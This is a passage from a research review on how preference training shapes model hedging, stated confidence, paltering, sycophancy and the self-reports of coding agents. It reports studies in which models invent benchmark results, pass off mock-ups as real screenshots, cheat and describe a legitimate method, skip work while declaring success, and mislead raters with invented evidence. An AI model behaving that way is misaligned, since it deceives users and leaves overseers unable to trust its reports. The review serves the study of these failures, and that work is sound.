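Advice to ask a pharmacist is warranted if the model is unreliable about drug interactions, and evasive if the model is reliable. A layperson can't tell from the wording which is true. Even a rater who knows the answer is correct can't tell from one response whether the model had good grounds for it or guessed.

A small calculation shows how this could affect training. Suppose a hedge costs c in reward because the answer seems less knowledgeable. It also saves d whenever the rater catches the answer being wrong, because the model gave some warning. If the answer is right with probability p and the rater catches a fraction k of wrong answers, hedging changes the expected reward by

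(1 − p) · k · d − c

With d = 1 and c = 0.25, a rater who catches every error rewards hedging whenever the model has less than a 75% chance of being right. If the rater catches 60% of errors, that threshold falls to about 58%. A rater who catches 25% or fewer never rewards hedging, however unsure the model is. Weak checking can thus remove hedges where users most need a warning, even if the rater's distaste for hedges stays the same.

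### Raters penalise doubt more than they reward certainty

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four preference datasets that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used to train a reward model. Raters penalised expressions of doubt, which the paper calls weakeners, but did not favour emphatic expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain", which it calls strengtheners. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They also slightly preferred plain texts to those with strengtheners.

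The reward model showed the same pattern much more strongly. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with short replies built around phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between plain statements and weakeners implies that the plain reply would be preferred 99.7% of the time. The replies were artificial, so I wouldn't take that figure literally, but it is far above the mild preference in the data.

 

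When prompted to express confidence, pretrained models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families produced more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF versions produced more strengtheners. A GPT-3 model with only supervised fine-tuning still produced more weakeners, which suggests that RLHF caused the shift. These models are now old, though, and their developers may have changed other things between versions.

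Removing a hedge can make people more likely to rely on an answer, even if nothing emphatic replaces it. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard trivia question or look it up, showing them only how the answer began. People said they would rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began by expressing certainty. When the answer began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

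Raters may have good reason to mark down hedged answers, because such answers are wrong more often. Across the nine models that Zhou and colleagues prompted, 53% of answers with strengtheners were correct, compared with 32% of those with weakeners. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) similarly reports that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. But a model in training can avoid the penalty by deleting "I think" from a wrong answer. The penalty is also sometimes undeserved. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers wrongly marked cautious texts as less accurate than ordinary ones.

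Hedges are a poor guide to errors. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, and wording predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.56. Only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive, and most were plain statements, the style that raters in the older datasets preferred. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that AI judges also preferred neutral wording to strengtheners, and that more capable judges were less swayed by hedges or strengtheners.

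### The same answer with and without a hedge

Ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways at once, so they can't show how much of the penalty is for the hedge itself. Fein and colleagues held the answer fixed and compared how five reward models scored "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions with known answers. One of the five was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested.

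When the correct answer was the hedged one, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a blunt wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. A reward model that can identify a correct answer could reasonably score it lower for a needless hedge, but not lower than a wrong answer. Scoring a wrong answer higher for being blunt is harder to defend, because a hedge prompts people to look the answer up.

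The researchers then removed the direction in each model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones. Afterwards, the reward models scored direct wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they had not. The models evidently contained some information about which answers were doubtful, but a general penalty on hedging had masked it. Average accuracy on a broad reward model benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

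Confidence labels gave a more mixed result. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the label each reward model preferred and the answer's correctness. The correlations ranged from roughly zero to 0.35. Fully removing the directions linked to these labels raised the correlation for one model from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it for two others, from 0.27 to 0.10 and from 0.35 to 0.13. For those two, the preference for high confidence was partly informative about correctness.

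### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested both reward models and policies. They took pairs of responses with known preferences and attached confidence scores from 0 to 10. Given two copies of one response, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with a confidence score of 7 to 10 than to the one with a score of 0 to 3, even when the response was the worse one in its original pair.

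The policies shifted in the same direction. Leng and colleagues used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, to compare a Llama 3 model before and after PPO, and a Tulu 2 model before and after DPO. In both models, stated confidence was more widely spread before training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

They proposed two fixes. PPO-M retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on responses that raters chose and low confidence on responses they rejected. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training. It first scores the response without its confidence statement, giving r, and then computes

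adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − r_avg) · (s − 0.5)

where r_avg is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above average, stating full confidence adds a point and stating none subtracts one. For a response one point below average, the signs reverse.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA when it answered without reasoning first. The last column adds accuracy and calibration error. Average stated confidence can't exceed this sum, and it equals the sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

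| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 | 92.6% |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 | 93.7% |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 | 99.7% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 | 89.1% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 | 81.6% |

Leng and colleagues' figures do not clearly support their claim that ordinary PPO worsens calibration. For Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell in nine of the 12 combinations of dataset and prompting style. The model already stated very high confidence before training, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed when its accuracy rose. For Mistral 7B, the changes were mostly small and included both increases and decreases in error.

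The more revealing run used the ordinary reward model, but a quarter of its single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's preference for high scores could affect training directly. Stated confidence rose to nearly 100%, and AUROC fell almost to chance. The covariance rule predicts this, because a preference for high numbers can act directly only on responses that contain numbers.

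Both fixes reduced calibration error considerably while keeping accuracy and chat benchmark scores close to those of ordinary PPO. On CommonsenseQA, however, neither raised AUROC above its level before training. The models' confidence scores fell overall but did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Neither fix uses correct answers, either. PPO-M trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on whichever answer raters chose, even if they chose a false explanation about ibuprofen.

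### When training adds hedges

Preference optimization can also increase hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. In a dataset that GPT-4V labelled, preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected ones of similar length. After DPO on labels from AI judges, LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedges as before. On one image-description benchmark, the share of responses with at least one hedge rose from 79% to 98%.

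These labels, rather than DPO itself, appear to favour hedging. When Liang and colleagues relabelled responses, using the model's internal activations to measure how well each one matched the image, the preferred and rejected responses contained almost equal numbers of hedges. The researchers also rewrote 96 responses to sound more tentative, and three recent AI judges scored the rewrites 0.17 to 0.20 points higher. But the rewriting added a stock opening and a filler sentence as well as hedges, so the test can't isolate the effect of hedging.

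The increase in hedging may also be partly justified. The three judges flagged between 56% and 64% of the untrained model's original responses as containing hallucinations, so many of them warranted hedging. The counts don't show whether the new hedges applied to the false claims. They also include words such as "indicating" and "suggesting", which can introduce an extra inference instead of expressing doubt.

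An answer can also avoid commitment by being vague. The claim that exercise "supports health" contains no hedge and sounds confident, but it is hard to prove wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to falsify. That could explain why the reward models they tested favoured vague answers, but it remains a conjecture about the training data. Training a policy on such rewards could both remove its hedges and make it less specific, and a count of hedging words would detect only the loss of hedges.

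The earlier formula suggests that whether raters punish or reward a hedge depends on how many errors they can catch. Someone judging a trivia answer without knowing the subject catches few errors, so hedging mostly lowers the reward. When judges can compare a description with the image, they can catch more false claims, and hedging then gives the model some protection from penalties. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains an image captioning model with a judge that checks captions claim by claim. Its designers expected the model to exploit this check with phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B", so they told the judge to count a hedge as an error when the image supports a definite claim. They also reduced the reward further for captions with too many such phrases.

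This explanation fits the studies, but they differ in task, judge and type of hedge, so none of them tests it directly. Instructions also matter. For example, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a rubric that gives a confident, entirely wrong answer 1 point out of 5 and "I don't know" 3 points. This rubric raises d in the formula, the amount by which a hedge reduces the penalty for a wrong answer, but the judge still has to recognise that the confident answer is wrong.

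Preference optimization does not always affect confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment in which stated confidence rose and calibration worsened only after researchers added a length penalty to RLHF.

### Confidence when a program checks the answer

Raters' inability to check answers may not be the only cause of overconfidence, which can persist even when a program checks every answer. Developers often train reasoning models with such a program, giving 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a model gets no credit for admitting doubt about a wrong one.

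Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed. One version earned only the right-or-wrong reward. The other also stated its confidence s and earned

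1 − (s − 1)² if correct, and −s² if wrong

This reward subtracts the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence s and the outcome. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when s equals p. That maximum is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some other calibration scores lack this property. With a logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of about −0.19, so the model would do better to give an answer certain to be wrong and state zero confidence.

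| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With calibration term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the right-or-wrong reward reduced calibration error, but only because accuracy improved. On the other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse. After training, the model's accuracy and calibration error added up to 100% on both HotpotQA and the other tasks, up from about 93% before, because it stated nearly complete confidence in every answer. Its AUROC was exactly 0.50.

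The model didn't state its confidence during right-or-wrong training, so no reward directly favoured high stated confidence. Training may have favoured reasoning that commits firmly to an answer, which raised stated confidence as a side effect. Whether or not this is the cause, checking every answer was not enough, and the reward also has to depend on whether the confidence was justified.

Damani and colleagues nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA by adding the calibration term, with little loss of accuracy. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The improvement from the calibration term carried over less well to unfamiliar tasks, where the error was still large at 0.21. The model's stated confidence was also sometimes high for several contradictory answers to the same question.

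In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers encourage bluffing when they optimize models for benchmarks that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. If both earn 0 points and a correct answer earns 1, guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They didn't train models to test their argument. They also reprint OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

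Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns 0. The expected score for answering is then positive only if the chance of being right exceeds t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, whereas it would gain 0.6 under ordinary grading. They want these penalties in mainstream benchmarks because a separate test for hallucinations would do little while most benchmarks still reward guessing.

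*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning along with the Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models can exploit some calibration rewards by declining to make an educated guess. This avoids confident errors, but users lose answers that would often have been right.

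## Do framing and emphasis drift towards what pleases?

An answer can be properly hedged, contain no false statements and still mislead through its choice of facts. Suppose an assistant tells the ibuprofen user that pharmacies sell the drug without a prescription, many people take it for back pain, and taking it with food can reduce stomach upset. Each statement is true, but together they leave the user thinking that ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril.

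A rater could look up every sentence in that answer and find nothing wrong. To notice the missing kidney warning, the rater has to know what a complete answer would contain, which is roughly what the user was asking. Comparing two responses helps if one includes the warning, because the rater can see the difference and ask whether it matters. If both omit it, the rater's choice gives no information about whether the warning matters. Emphasis is a milder version of the problem. A rater can see that the warning comes in the last line, after a long paragraph on stretching, but needs medical knowledge to judge whether it should have come first.

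Paltering is the usual term for misleading someone with literally true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated shop. A customer wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The assistant's product list shows that models A and C have the filter, at $363 and $302, but doesn't specify the filter type for model B, at $268. Before preference optimization, the assistant recommends C. Afterwards it recommends B as "the cheapest option that may meet your requirement", mentions C as a good but more expensive alternative, and never tells the customer that C definitely has the filter. The word "may" keeps the main recommendation literally true, but the reply isn't pure paltering, because it also calls B popular with customers, which nothing in the list supports.

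### A shop where only the assistant sees the products

Liang and colleagues used this shop to measure what preference optimization does to an assistant whose evaluators cannot see the facts. They compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction, taking the trained versions from an earlier study. In each scenario, the assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The assistant has a list of eight features for each product, sometimes with gaps, but the customer sees only the prices.

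The researchers varied what the list said about the cheapest product. The one feature the customer had asked for was present, absent or unspecified, which gave 3,600 scenarios in all. A customer would be happiest to hear that the cheapest product has the feature, so honesty and pleasing the customer conflict whenever it doesn't. Another language model classified what the assistant had told the customer. The table shows how often the assistant said the product had the feature.

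| Feature in the assistant's list | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

True assurances also became more common, so training mostly taught the assistant to say yes. Because the three cases are equally frequent in this test, we can calculate how often a yes was correct. For Llama 3 8B, that share fell from about 73% before training to 39% after, barely better than the 33% a customer would get by assuming every product has the feature.

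The model still seemed to keep track of the facts. The researchers asked it separately whether the product had the feature, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They calculated a "Bullshit Index", named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech without regard for truth. The index is 1 minus the absolute correlation between that belief and what the assistant told the customer, so it is near 0 if the two are closely related and near 1 if they are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the belief measure is crude, because the probability of a single word may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

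They also report that training increased deception more when the feature was unspecified than when it was absent. This depends on whether the increase is measured in absolute or relative terms. For Llama 3 8B, unfounded assurances rose by 64 percentage points and plainly false ones by 56, but unfounded assurances became four times as common, while false ones became nearly six times as common.

Only the assistant's information differs between the two conditions, so that contrast does not test checkability. The customer sees only the price in both, and can no more check a claim about an absent feature than one about an unspecified feature. A fair test would change what the customer or evaluator can see, for example by asking for feedback after the purchase. Even when the assistant's own list ruled the feature out, it still promised the feature about two times in three, so clear information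 to the contrary gave the customer little protection.

### From false claims to misleading selection

The figures so far concern selection only indirectly, because a promise of a missing feature is simply false. Liang and colleagues also had an AI judge, o3-mini, mark replies for four kinds of misleading language. These were paltering, unverified claims (assertions without support), empty rhetoric (persuasive-sounding language that adds no substance) and weasel words (such as "many experts say"). The replies came from the shop and two other benchmarks. One of these, BullshitEval, has 2,400 scenarios in which an assistant advises on products or services. The other covers political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories.

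| Reported rise after RLHF | Simulated shop | BullshitEval | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |

Every form increased on every benchmark, but the increases outside the shop were far smaller. The shop and the trained models come from the same earlier study, so the large increases in the shop probably reflect behaviour close to what the training rewarded, and the smaller ones reflect how far that behaviour carried over to other settings. Paltering, the form most relevant to emphasis, increased more than any other form in the shop but less than any other on each of the remaining benchmarks.

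After training, evaluators gave over 80% of responses in the shop the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. The customers' purchases suggest that some of this satisfaction was misplaced. In a regression of the purchase's value to the customer on the four kinds of language, the coefficient for paltering fell from −0.49 to −0.89, while the one for unverified claims hardly changed. But the regression can't separate the effect of paltering from that of the situations that prompt it. If the trained assistant mostly palters when the cheapest product lacks the feature, customers in those scenarios would do worse even without the paltering.

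These models are small and now old, and the counts depend heavily on the AI judge. To check the judge, Liang and colleagues had ten participants assess each of 30 replies for each kind of language. The participants hardly agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The AI judge matched the majority verdict 70% of the time on paltering and 90% on unverified claims. It matched perfectly in the easy cases, where at least 80% of participants agreed.

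Participants may have disagreed over paltering because they saw only the user's questions and the replies, so they had to spot omissions without a list of the facts. That can't be the whole explanation, since weasel words are visible in the replies and produced even less agreement. Whatever the cause, a preference dataset built from such people's choices would contain very little usable evidence against paltering. The figures for false assurances are more trustworthy, because the judge only had to identify what the assistant had said about one feature and the researchers knew the truth.

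Prompts, as well as training, can make a model select facts this way. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to serve both the user and an institution with its own commercial interests, paltering rose by 9.7% and unverified claims by 26.1%, with no change to the model. Many BullshitEval scenarios also make the assistant a seller, for instance of a used car with engine misfires. Some of the emphasis on a product's good side in such settings therefore comes from following the prompt.

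### Accepting the user's framing

An assistant can please a user by not challenging the premise of a question. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a form of sycophancy, even though the user may not have stated any belief that a rater could check. In one of its examples, a longboarder who has had some bad falls and nearly been hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A person replies that the longboarder sounds normal and healthy, and that fear is a valuable friend. GPT-4o instead offers strategies for rebuilding confidence.

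Their broader idea comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used "face" for the self-image people try to maintain in front of others. They define social sycophancy as preserving the user's face to excess, by reassuring the user or avoiding correction. To measure it, they gave eight models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had also answered. GPT-4o labelled every answer, and agreed with the majority of three human annotators more than 83% of the time on each measure.

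| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the user's framing | 90% | 60% |
| Reassures the user emotionally | 76% | 22% |
| Uses indirect or tentative language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection | 53% | 17% |

The gap on framing is the smallest of the four. People accepted the framing more often than not, and were often right to, since most questions don't rest on a bad premise. *FIGS* (2026), a later sycophancy benchmark, tested the framing score on replies of controlled quality. In one comparison, it was the only score that distinguished a flattering reply from a sound one. But when *FIGS* varied the style of delivery, correct replies also got high framing scores. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean that 90% of replies are flattering, and the difference between the score and the human rate is more informative than the score itself.

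The score can also improve without the advice getting better. When Cheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to resist the user's framing, it accepted that framing significantly less often, but it tended to challenge premises superficially, without the useful redirection that people gave. A rater who took any challenge as a sign of independent thought would reward these superficial challenges.

Moral conflicts allow a cleaner test, because two people can describe the same dispute. The 2026 version of the work, *ELEPHANT*, covers 11 models. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and retells some of them from the other party's side. In 48% of conflicts, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they had done nothing wrong. This comparison doesn't depend on how people phrase advice, but it relies on the forum's verdict that one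 side was at fault, and the forum is not an authority on morals.

### Do raters reward it?

Sycophancy in finished models doesn't show that preference optimization caused it. To look for a cause, Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three public preference datasets. The preferred responses contained significantly more emotional reassurance and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their acceptance of the user's framing. By the covariance rule, choices like these would push a model to be more reassuring and indirect but leave its acceptance of framing roughly unchanged.

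In the best-known incident, by contrast, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after public complaints that the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's account of the episode is one of the works usually cited for the view that human preferences, and the reward models trained on them, favour sycophantic answers. The account is useful evidence, but it covers only one release, and outsiders can't rerun the training without the suspected cause to test it.

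Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did something closer to that with three open model families whose developers released a copy of the model from the end of each training stage. They tested every copy on the advice questions and the Reddit posts. The table shows the change during the preference stage alone, in percentage points. The developers used DPO at this stage for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and a related method for SmolLM3.

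| Change during preference optimization | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts framing, advice questions | +3.3 | −8.4 | −0.1 |
| Accepts framing, posts where the forum blamed the writer | +1.0 | −17.2 | −1.5 |
| Tells both parties they did nothing wrong | −24.0 | +6.5 | +1.9 |
| Reassures emotionally, advice questions | −4.5 | +5.6 | −3.7 |
| Avoids direct guidance, posts where the forum blamed the writer | −3.9 | +18.1 | +15.7 |

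Acceptance of framing barely changed in two model families and fell in the third. It was already high straight after pretraining, when the models accepted the user's framing in 80% to 86% of their answers to the advice questions, and in 91% to 94% of the coherent ones. A model that has learned to continue text will usually follow a question with an answer, and an answer normally takes the question's premise for granted.

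On the advice questions, reassurance rose mainly during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains a model on example answers. The pretrained models reassured the user in 22% to 30% of answers, close to the human rate of 19%, and the fine-tuned models did so in 65% to 84%. Preference optimization then raised the rate only slightly or lowered it. On the Reddit posts, indirectness rose substantially during preference optimization in two of the three model families, while reassurance rose by 14 points in OLMo 3 and fell in the other two. Raters in the datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined favoured both indirect language and reassurance, so the Reddit results fit those preferences only in part.

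Across three sycophancy benchmarks and three model families, preference optimization raised the overall score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. That conclusion seems right for acceptance of framing in these models, and it counts against the simple idea that preference optimization increases whatever raters can't check. A feature already present in nine answers out of ten has little room to grow, so the fall in OLMo 3 is stronger evidence than the lack of a rise in the other two families.

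The wider conclusion is less secure. Much of the fine-tuning data in these families consists of answers by larger commercial models that had already been through preference optimization. That earlier training could have given the larger models a tendency to reassure, which their answers then passed on, making it look like an effect of fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility but can't rule it out because the larger models' training is secret. The preference data also differ from what a popular chatbot collects. The Tülu 3 mixture relies on AI judges, which have no self-image for a response to flatter.

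They also found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly different training texts activate it. Fine-tuning data activated it about as much as preference data did, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. But preference optimization learns from the difference between the chosen and the rejected response, not from the average text. In all three model families the chosen responses activated the direction more, so the preference data did slightly favour agreement.

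### Agents that report on their own work

Many models now do long tasks alone and then summarize what they did. The user often reads only the summary, much like the user in Lang and colleagues' example who judged an installation by its log. Here too, the model selects which problems to mention and how prominently.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes months of such work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly stopped early and declared the task finished. Its reports listed at length what it had done, sometimes with neat checkmarks, and left out or played down the rest. It tended to skip the harder parts, where a gap wasn't immediately obvious. Sometimes a limitations section mentioned these parts without making clear that the model had simply skipped them. Opus 4.6 did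 this less.

Greenblatt had not seen these models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. If he asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it would typically admit at once that it hadn't. He calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking, and thinks it more likely reflects a collection of habits that did well in training than a coherent plan.

The pattern also affected AI reviewers. Greenblatt found that a separate copy of the model gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work if he told it to be critical and to distrust existing descriptions. But on harder tasks, write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that the model had achieved something it hadn't. The reviewers' scores could bear surprisingly little relation to real progress, partly because the model got less done but looked better in runs where it cheated and overstated its results. If developers train on scores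 like these, misleading reports will earn more reward than candid ones.

These observations fit the hypothesis well, since the overselling was worst where checking was hardest. But they come mostly from one person's experience, and Greenblatt points out that he uses the models in unusual ways and near the limits of their ability. The tasks that were hard to check were also often large and difficult. Models fail more often on difficult tasks and so have more failures to oversell, which would produce some of the same pattern even if the difficulty of checking had no effect.

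He gave a 70% chance that within a year the problem would be greatly reduced on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good result is. This prediction is useful for the hypothesis because it specifies where the improvement should stop.

Tests of coding agents in August 2026 measured how often some of these failures occur. In one, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a charting program draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds, but an overloaded machine made the timing tool unreliable. When the model described its changes, it reported a benchmark result it had never obtained. Researchers reran this last step 100 times, and the model invented a result 38 times. An automated reviewer then asked whether the model had verified the speed, and 109 of 691 replies (16%) contained made-up measurements.

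In another run, the model reached the target only by changing how the program coloured the charts, which made the output fail a comparison with the previous version. When a reviewer asked whether the output was correct, 39 of 100 replies were seriously misleading. In one, the model reported that the shapes matched exactly and presented the new colours as an intentional trade-off, but did not plainly disclose the failed comparison. This resembles the vacuum cleaner reply, except that the person asking was a code reviewer rather than a customer.

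Omissions can matter just as much. The researchers asked the same model to add a dark mode to a web application and take a screenshot for the user to review, on a machine where the screenshot tool could not work. In 22 of 175 runs (13%), the model supplied a mock-up without disclosing that it was not a real screenshot.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was told to guess a secret number from unreliable hints and not to find it out any other way. When part of the grade depended on a summary of its method, it cheated in 50 of 89 runs, and 46 of those 50 summaries described a legitimate search. When asked afterwards whether the work was complete and correct, it acknowledged in its private reasoning in 62% of cases that it was not, but told the user so in only 15%.

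Most of these rates come from rerunning a moment when a model had already gone wrong, or from puzzles that invite cheating, so they don't show how often agents mislead people in everyday use. Models also differ a great deal. In a smaller test, a user showed each model a spam filter's prompt and test cases, and asked for more varied examples to improve the prompt. Qwen3-coder copied test cases into the prompt in 15 of 20 runs and never disclosed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro copied them in 11 runs and disclosed it in two, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied them.

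### How much of this comes from preferences?

Developers train coding agents on automatic tests as well as on preferences, and none of these observations compares the same agent before and after preference optimization. The shop experiment makes that comparison, but with small models on a very different task. So the link between preference optimization and misleading reports rests on an argument about incentives.

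Tests that run the code don't check the description of the changes, so they don't directly reward an invented benchmark result. A person or an AI judge who reads the description may well reward it. Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. If those graders are people or AI judges, that is the mechanism this report is about. DeepSeek's reasoning is weak evidence for this, because before a misleading report it usually contained no plan to mislead, only a remark such as "Let me summarize what I've done". That fits a habit of writing reports that graders like, but it also fits a habit learned from the many human-written change descriptions in the pretraining data, most of which report that something now works.

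Tests can also encourage misleading reports indirectly. If they cover only part of a task, a model that skips the rest still gets full reward, and its report can then mislead by omitting what it skipped. Training on tests may also change how agreeable a model is in conversation. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language research rose by 2.2 percentage points during preference optimization and by 11.7 points during the next stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

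## Does the shift disappear when the evaluator can see the facts?

The shop experiment compared an assistant before and after training, but the customers knew equally little both times. A more direct test would vary what the evaluator knows, because the effect should shrink once raters can check the facts. Several experiments come close, but most also change something else.

### Three minutes with the story

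In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training makes a model more often right or only more convincing. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems. Both tasks have known solutions, so the researchers could check whether raters' verdicts were correct.

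They trained small models with PPO on three rewards. For the reading task, a task-specific reward model imitated people's earlier verdicts on arguments about such questions, and a general one imitated users' votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, a program earned 1 point if it passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

Raters then judged responses from before and after training without knowing which was which. For reading, 35 experienced readers could see the passage but had only three minutes per question, enough to read about a fifth of it at an ordinary 250 words a minute. For programming, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

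| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain their increase. Raters also didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

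With the task-specific reward, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points and the error rate by 15.6. If about half the answers were correct throughout, approval of correct answers must have fallen by roughly 10 points. Training seems to have made correct answers less convincing and wrong ones more convincing, perhaps because the model supported both with dubious evidence.

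Raters' written explanations of their verdicts give some idea of what fooled them. On the reading task, the model invented evidence even before training, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, it was more plausible. In a question about open-access publishing, the trained model made up economic statistics, and a rater agreed with it because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which raters caught easily. After training, it argued consistently for its choice and made subtler errors of reasoning.

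These examples were selected, so they don't show how common each tactic was. But most of them use emphasis, evidence and tone to support an answer that a rater lacks the time to check, as the hypothesis predicts.

### What the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend this work and found serious problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). On the reading task, the reward models were given the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could score answers only on whether the argument sounded right.

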